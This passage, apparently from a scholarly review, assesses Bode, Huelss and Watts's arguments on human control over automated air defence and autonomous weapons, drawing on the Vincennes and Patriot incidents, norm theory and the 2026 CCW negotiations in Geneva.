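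Ding blames the design of the display for part of this mistake. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on scratch paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s without success. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received data on a descending plane. This explanation is plausible but not established. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

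Bode and Huelss rightly call the incident a failure of human-machine interaction. But it does not fit their argument that operators cannot doubt the computer, because this crew should have believed its computer. Jaffe's indicator would also have increased automation, because the computer would have made a comparison that people had to make themselves.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missile launches, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted the computer and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system provided early warning and had no weapons of its own, although Bode and Huelss describe it as missile defence. Petrov did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, so he had a reason for doubt that was independent of the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable reason. Petrov's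 case is good evidence that a person can make a difference, though a single success under such pressure isn't much to rely on.

In 2016, Azerbaijan reportedly used an Israeli Harop to attack a bus carrying Armenian volunteers in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven. Bode and Huelss point out that the Harop can attack autonomously, but do not say whether it did so here. Its autonomous mode homes in on radar signals, which a bus does not emit, so an operator probably guided the Harop by camera. Without evidence to the contrary, the attack should not count as autonomous.

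Bode and Watts add two more cases in which air defence systems shot down airliners. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, killing 176. Investigators have not established how much of either engagement was automatic. The Buk launcher was apparently operating without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it. The Tor's crew had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire, lacked a full picture of the air traffic and, according to Iran, had no working communications link to their superiors.

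In three of the five failures in Bode and Watts's study, including the Tornado case, the crew was largely cut off from other units. Better communications might have prevented some of these deaths without any change in automation. Bode and Watts give this too little weight, though it fits their view that operators need to understand the wider situation.

### Numbers that outrun an operator

Bode and Huelss also argue from the scale of modern systems. They quote SIPRI's statement that the Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and ask whether anyone could meaningfully supervise that. These figures are more relevant here than their overstated count of 154 weapons in use.

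Bode and Watts, citing a trade website, give the limit as "up to 36" targets and the response time as nine or ten seconds. Both versions describe the system's reported capability, and crews may never have come close to using all of it. Still, one person who had to approve 36 targets in ten seconds would have less than a third of a second for each, so the only real decision would be whether to turn the automatic mode on.

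### Human error and the three conditions

Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy rejects much of this reasoning in his Air University Press review of Bode and Huelss's 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, which also uses five air defence failures. Highley says that human error was the root cause of all five, so we can learn little about autonomy from them, and that some even support the case for more autonomy.

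Highley has a point about the *Vincennes*, but what counts as the "root cause" depends on where an investigator stops looking. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes*, and none to the company that developed Aegis. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado, warns that many accident analyses stop once they find an operator to blame, even though the system's design may have influenced the operator's choice. The Patriot crews mostly did what the Army had trained them to do, so it is hard to call their actions human error and rule out the system as a cause.

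Highley also complains that the book ignores the far more numerous successes. This is fair, since nobody can work out how dangerous a system is from its five worst incidents alone. However, successes are weaker evidence about control, because a crew that approved everything the computer suggested would have a perfect record as long as the computer was right.

Highley also denies that Aegis is a black box, because it does what people have programmed it to do, they can leave automatic mode whenever they like, and its records show unambiguously afterwards why it acted. This is a good answer to the concern in the chapter about opaque algorithms, which hardly applies to software of this age. It is less helpful to an operator who has seconds to decide and cannot wait for the record. Highley also argues that air defence systems are not truly autonomous because people designed and programmed them,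 but by that test no machine could be autonomous.

Bode and Watts base their case on more than the accidents. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and found a general trend towards automating more of the work. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and admit that they seldom know what rules crews follow in practice. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what the machines can do than of how much control people have. They propose that international law should require three things of the operator in each specific decision to attack:

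1. an understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses
2. an adequate understanding of the situation
3. the capacity to scrutinise the system's choice instead of simply trusting it

The operator must also be able to call off the attack. These conditions are much more precise than Roff and Moyes's list and explain the Patriot losses well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met neither the second nor the third condition, and the officer who readied the launchers before the F-18 was lost did not meet the first.

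These conditions would also be very hard to meet. Bode and Watts report that several of the short-range systems in their catalogue take only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Nobody can scrutinise much in that time, so the conditions, read strictly, would rule out the automatic mode of a gun that protects a ship from an incoming missile. Hawley, who is as pessimistic about human supervisors as anyone cited here, still thinks that high automation is necessary against a large missile attack. Ding would rather involve operators early in the design of the software, when it can still be changed.

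For weapons that shoot only at missiles, it seems more sensible to apply the conditions to the decision to switch on automatic mode, with strict limits on where, for how long and against what the weapon can fire. Bode and Watts resist letting such limits replace an operator's judgement, and they have a reason to, because Patriot crews also thought they were firing at missiles when they were not.

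## How military practice can set norms before treaties do

Bode and Huelss think armies can establish what is acceptable in the use of weapons through their daily routines, before governments negotiate any rules. People usually expect the opposite order, in which campaigners describe a danger, governments negotiate, and armies then change what they do or refuse to. Bode and Huelss believe practice has already set a norm in air defence, and that this makes a new rule on human control harder to agree.

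### What is right and what works

Bode and Huelss (2018) set out the theory behind this claim in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. Constructivism is a school of international relations that explains what states do partly by their shared ideas of proper conduct. Bode and Huelss criticised constructivists for concentrating on norms that came out of public debate, such as those on nuclear weapons, and on what they call fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right. They added procedural norms, which concern what works. An organisation comes to see one way of doing a job as proper because it is efficient, even if outsiders have never discussed it.

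A procedural norm can change what a fundamental norm means without changing its wording. One example is the principle that people must control the use of force. Bode and Huelss cite Noel Sharkey's scale of five levels of human supervision. At one end, a person deliberates about a particular target before starting an attack. Further along, a person chooses from a list drawn up by a program, and further still the program chooses and the person has a limited time to veto. A government could describe each of these as human control, so Bode and Huelss expect practice to decide what the phrase means. This part of the theory fits the American officials who accepted "a warm body" at a control station as "positive human control".

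A procedural norm can also displace a fundamental one. Computers process sensor data faster than people do, and once winning battles depends on speed, an officer who waits for a person's approval may look bad at the job. Efficiency then becomes the standard of good conduct, whatever the official principle is.

The chapter instead distinguishes deliberative from non-deliberative practices. Deliberative practices result from reflection or negotiation, like the talks in Geneva. Non-deliberative practices are the routines of developing, testing and using weapons, which people seldom put into words. This distinction doesn't match the one from 2018. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is largely a set of procedures, but officials deliberated over it. Robert Graves's reluctance to shoot a bathing enemy was moral, but it didn't come from a negotiated rule. Bode and Huelss are particularly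 worried about procedures that nobody discussed, so their evidence has to be about those.

### The drone precedent

Bode and Huelss's precedent is targeted killing, the planned killing of a particular person who is not in custody. They argue that access to drones made the practice seem acceptable to some states. American policy did change. In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings as extrajudicial. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed a suspected al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, and hundreds of strikes followed in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

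Bode and Huelss point to two legal concepts that states stretched to justify the strikes. One was imminence. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers accept that it may also act just before an imminent one. An attack used to count as imminent only if it left no time for anything else. In a white paper that NBC News published in 2013, the US Justice Department said that officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Roughly, it was enough that an al-Qaeda leader had recently been involved in threatening activities and had not renounced them.

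The other concept was attribution. On the traditional view, a state could use force in self-defence on another country's territory only if that country was responsible for the attack. The United States argued that it could also strike armed groups in a country that was "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Britain moved in the same direction in 2015, when a Royal Air Force drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria and the government justified the strike as self-defence.

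None of this changed customary international law, the unwritten but binding rules that form when states behave in a general and consistent way because they believe the law allows or requires it. Few states were carrying out drone strikes, and the CIA's programme was officially secret for years, so the practice was neither general nor openly justified. Bode and Huelss conclude that the strikes nevertheless created grey areas, where a government could find a justification for using force more easily than before, and that lawyers who look only for custom will miss this change.

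A lawyer might reply that the tests worked as intended. Customary law requires a belief about the law because habits, and even violations, can be common without being lawful. Bode and Huelss can answer that they are describing what states consider appropriate, which is a less demanding standard than law. But then they need their own test for telling a norm from a habit, and the chapter doesn't provide one.

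The precedent has two further problems. First, the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the ambassador's criticism and the strike in Yemen, and they probably did more to change American views than the drone did. Israel had carried out many of its killings with helicopters. Drones made the policy cheaper and safer to continue, which may be why it lasted so long. Second, lawyers wrote down much of the new reasoning in memos, speeches and letters to the UN, which was deliberation even when the memos were secret. The drone case is good evidence that a few powerful states can loosen a standard without a treaty, but weaker evidence that routines can do so without discussion.

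### Air defence and "legacy" systems

Air defence fits the theory more closely. Engineers, trainers and commanders settled how much time a Patriot operator has to look at a symbol on a screen over decades, mostly for practical reasons and without any negotiation in Geneva. The chapter calls the result a norm, "in the sense of an emerging understanding of appropriateness", that nobody has put into words or reflected on. A diplomat who proposes a demanding standard of human control is therefore competing with a much weaker standard that many armed forces already follow.

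Bode and Huelss add that states with such weapons have kept them out of the Geneva talks by calling them "legacy" systems. The talks' official subject makes this easier, because it is "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", and a missile battery from the 1980s is hard to describe as emerging. If diplomats never examine the older weapons, they can't ask whether human control over them is good enough.

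The exclusion is better evidence than silence because somebody had to argue for it. It shows that some governments wanted to keep these weapons as they were, but it doesn't quite show a settled norm. If everyone already agreed that this much automation was appropriate, the weapons' owners would have little to fear from a discussion. They may have suspected that other states would object if asked.

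### What silence can and cannot show

Much of the inference depends on how we interpret silence, which is evidence of acceptance only if a state knew what was going on and had some reason to speak. Britain after 2003 is the best example for Bode and Huelss. It knew from its own inquiry how its two airmen had died, and a minister criticised the Patriot in Parliament, but Britain did not campaign against automated air defence. This looks like acceptance of the automation, combined with anger about how the Americans had used it.

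The Russian S-400 is much weaker evidence that silence means acceptance. The chapter notes that nobody has contested it for an unacceptable form of human control, but outsiders know little about how Russian crews operate it and would have to base any objection on sales material. In many of the countries that own automatic air defence systems, the most likely explanation for silence is habit. They bought the weapon with its modes and manuals, and no one had a reason to raise the question of human control.

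A habit can still become a norm. It has done so when an army can no longer drop it without being criticised or at least expected to give an excuse. The claim that practice sets norms would therefore be weaker if armies with the same system followed very different rules, or if a government could forbid the automatic mode without allies or its own officers thinking this odd. It would also be weaker if armies accepted automation against missiles but kept refusing it for other targets, because that would suggest they were judging each use on its merits.

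Some of the evidence supports Bode and Huelss's claim that military practice can set norms before treaties do. After the Patriot accidents, the US Air Force restricted the batteries for years, and buyers of the Super aEgis II gun turret insisted on a human check. But the American restrictions were a response to airmen's deaths and left the Patriot's design largely unchanged. Rules of engagement and training manuals would provide better evidence, but armed forces mostly keep them secret, which makes the claim equally hard to establish or refute.

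### Highley's objections to the theory

Jason Highley, the US Navy commander who blamed the air defence failures on human error, also criticised the theory in his review of the 2022 book. He thinks Bode and Huelss move from describing how norms form to campaigning for the norms they think should exist.

Bode and Huelss were fairly open about their views. In 2018 they wrote that they wanted to contribute to the debate about a pre-emptive ban, and that the practices "should be very closely monitored". Scholars may hold opinions about their subject, but a logical objection is more serious. If practice determines what counts as appropriate human control, then the Patriot crews had an appropriate amount of it, and it makes no sense to call their control "compromised". To criticise the practice, Bode and Huelss need a standard that comes from somewhere else. The chapter more or less assumes one.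 Bode's later work with Tom Watts supplies it, in the three conditions an operator should meet. That is probably the best available reply, although it rests on an argument about law and ethics that the theory of norms cannot provide.

Highley also objects that the theory treats procedural norms as less legitimate than fundamental ones. The 2018 definitions do give grounds for this objection, since they contrast "morally right" with "functionally suitable", but a procedure can be both. A warship crew that shoots down an incoming missile in time is efficient and also saves lives. Checklists and abort procedures are procedural norms too, and the Air Force's restrictions after 2003 show that a procedure can increase human control.

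Still, Bode and Huelss have a reasonable point about who decides. Governments negotiate treaties partly in public, and legislators can reject them, but an engineer's choice of how many seconds an operator gets may never reach a legislator. Their complaint is about the lack of debate, so it would apply even to a good procedure.

### Cheap guidance and the Collingridge dilemma

Bode and Huelss end the chapter with a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, industries and armies depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Bode and Huelss thought AI in weapons was still at the early stage in 2021, so guiding it was possible and comparatively cheap.

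This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the chapter. If decades of air defence have already set a norm, the period when governments could easily shape one ended long ago. Both claims can be true only if the old norm does not automatically carry over to new weapons, so governments can still treat a drone that searches for people differently from a battery that shoots at missiles. That seems right, but it also means the air defence norm is weaker than the chapter sometimes suggests.

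Guidance was easy mainly in engineering terms and was already difficult politically. Bode and Huelss recorded in 2018 that the parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held three informal meetings before creating a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. Any party could block a decision, and some were building the weapons.

Changing course has since become harder. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. However, the period of early choice may not be quite over. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites activists who said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely rolled out.

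### The draft text of September 2026

The Geneva talks did make some progress on a draft text. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a phrase quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

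The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, the weapon and its supporting technology must together be "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with deadly results, while no operator intervenes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the word "capable" greatly widens the definition. Networked sensors and software might fall under it simply because they could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to give them the legal review that they give new weapons.

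The word "capable" also matters for older weapons. A Patriot battery that can fire by itself is still capable of doing so when its crew has chosen the mode that requires approval, so the definition, read literally, covers it in either mode. That is wider than the ICRC's wording and leaves less room for calling the battery a legacy system. A gun that shoots only at missiles might fall outside the definition, since destroying a missile doesn't normally kill anyone. But a definition alone doesn't oblige an army to do anything, and states could still exempt existing weapons when they write the rules.

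The text seems to have become weaker on human control. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reports that the draft lost wording on human control and on protection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the report for not fully reflecting the group's progress, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

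### The review conference of November 2026

The 128 parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which could have opened those negotiations. In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland had called for a strict mandate. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

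Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the delegates had to carry on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the week. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority at first. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood, and during the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both expressions, and they were gone from the draft by half past three.

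The parties adopted the remaining text early on Saturday 21 November. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons under international humanitarian law, and a group of experts is to report in 2028. The instrument may be binding, partly binding or non-binding. The reported wording of the mandate sets no standard of human control and makes no special provision for existing systems, so both questions remain open.

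*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the result as a significant step forward. The ambassador, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold, by contrast, considers the process non-committal and notes that Russia and the United States each keep a veto. They would have kept it even if the text had said "negotiate", because the CCW always decides by consensus. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably the greater defeat, because the parties no longer agree even on what kind of rules they are writing.

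Bode and Huelss were right that the talks would drag on while armies kept developing the weapons, but it is less clear that they were right about the reason. Their theory suggests that established practice makes a new norm harder to agree on because states have grown used to the practice. But most states in Geneva had not grown used to it, and support for binding rules increased while autonomy spread. A few governments with the technology blocked the majority. They had a veto and wanted to keep their weapons, which explains the outcome without any theory of norms.

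The theory fits the details of the drafts better. In one version, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with that law. If the parties adopt a text like this, armed forces will have to decide what its general words require, and the easiest answer will be what they already do. That would be the refilling that Bode and Huelss described in 2018.

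### Who wants a treaty

Bode and Huelss observe that most countries in favour of a ban are developing countries, and attribute this to their history of invasion by richer ones. The observation was accurate when the chapter appeared. In August 2020 campaigners counted 30 states that wanted a ban, of which only Austria and the Holy See were European.

By 2026 the supporters were a more varied group. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) gives the *Guardian*'s figure of more than 100. Both figures are for supporters of binding rules, which need not include a complete ban, so they can't be compared directly with the 30. Developing countries must still be the majority, because there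 are too few rich countries to make up half of such a group. But the seven states that led the push for a treaty within a year included four rich ones, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, along with Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

Wealth does not predict opposition very well either. Stanciuc reports that, according to diplomats who spoke to Politico, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in resisting binding rules. France and Germany had joined Ireland's call for a strict mandate in October. At the conference, France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Whether a state has such weapons, or plans to, seems to matter more than whether it is rich, which fits the chapter's emphasis on practice better than its remark about developing countries.

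The majority could still negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines after the CCW had produced only limited restrictions. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa. Armies had laid mines for decades, and many officers considered them a normal part of defence. Long-standing practice therefore does not make a stricter norm impossible. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted to be able to use mines again.
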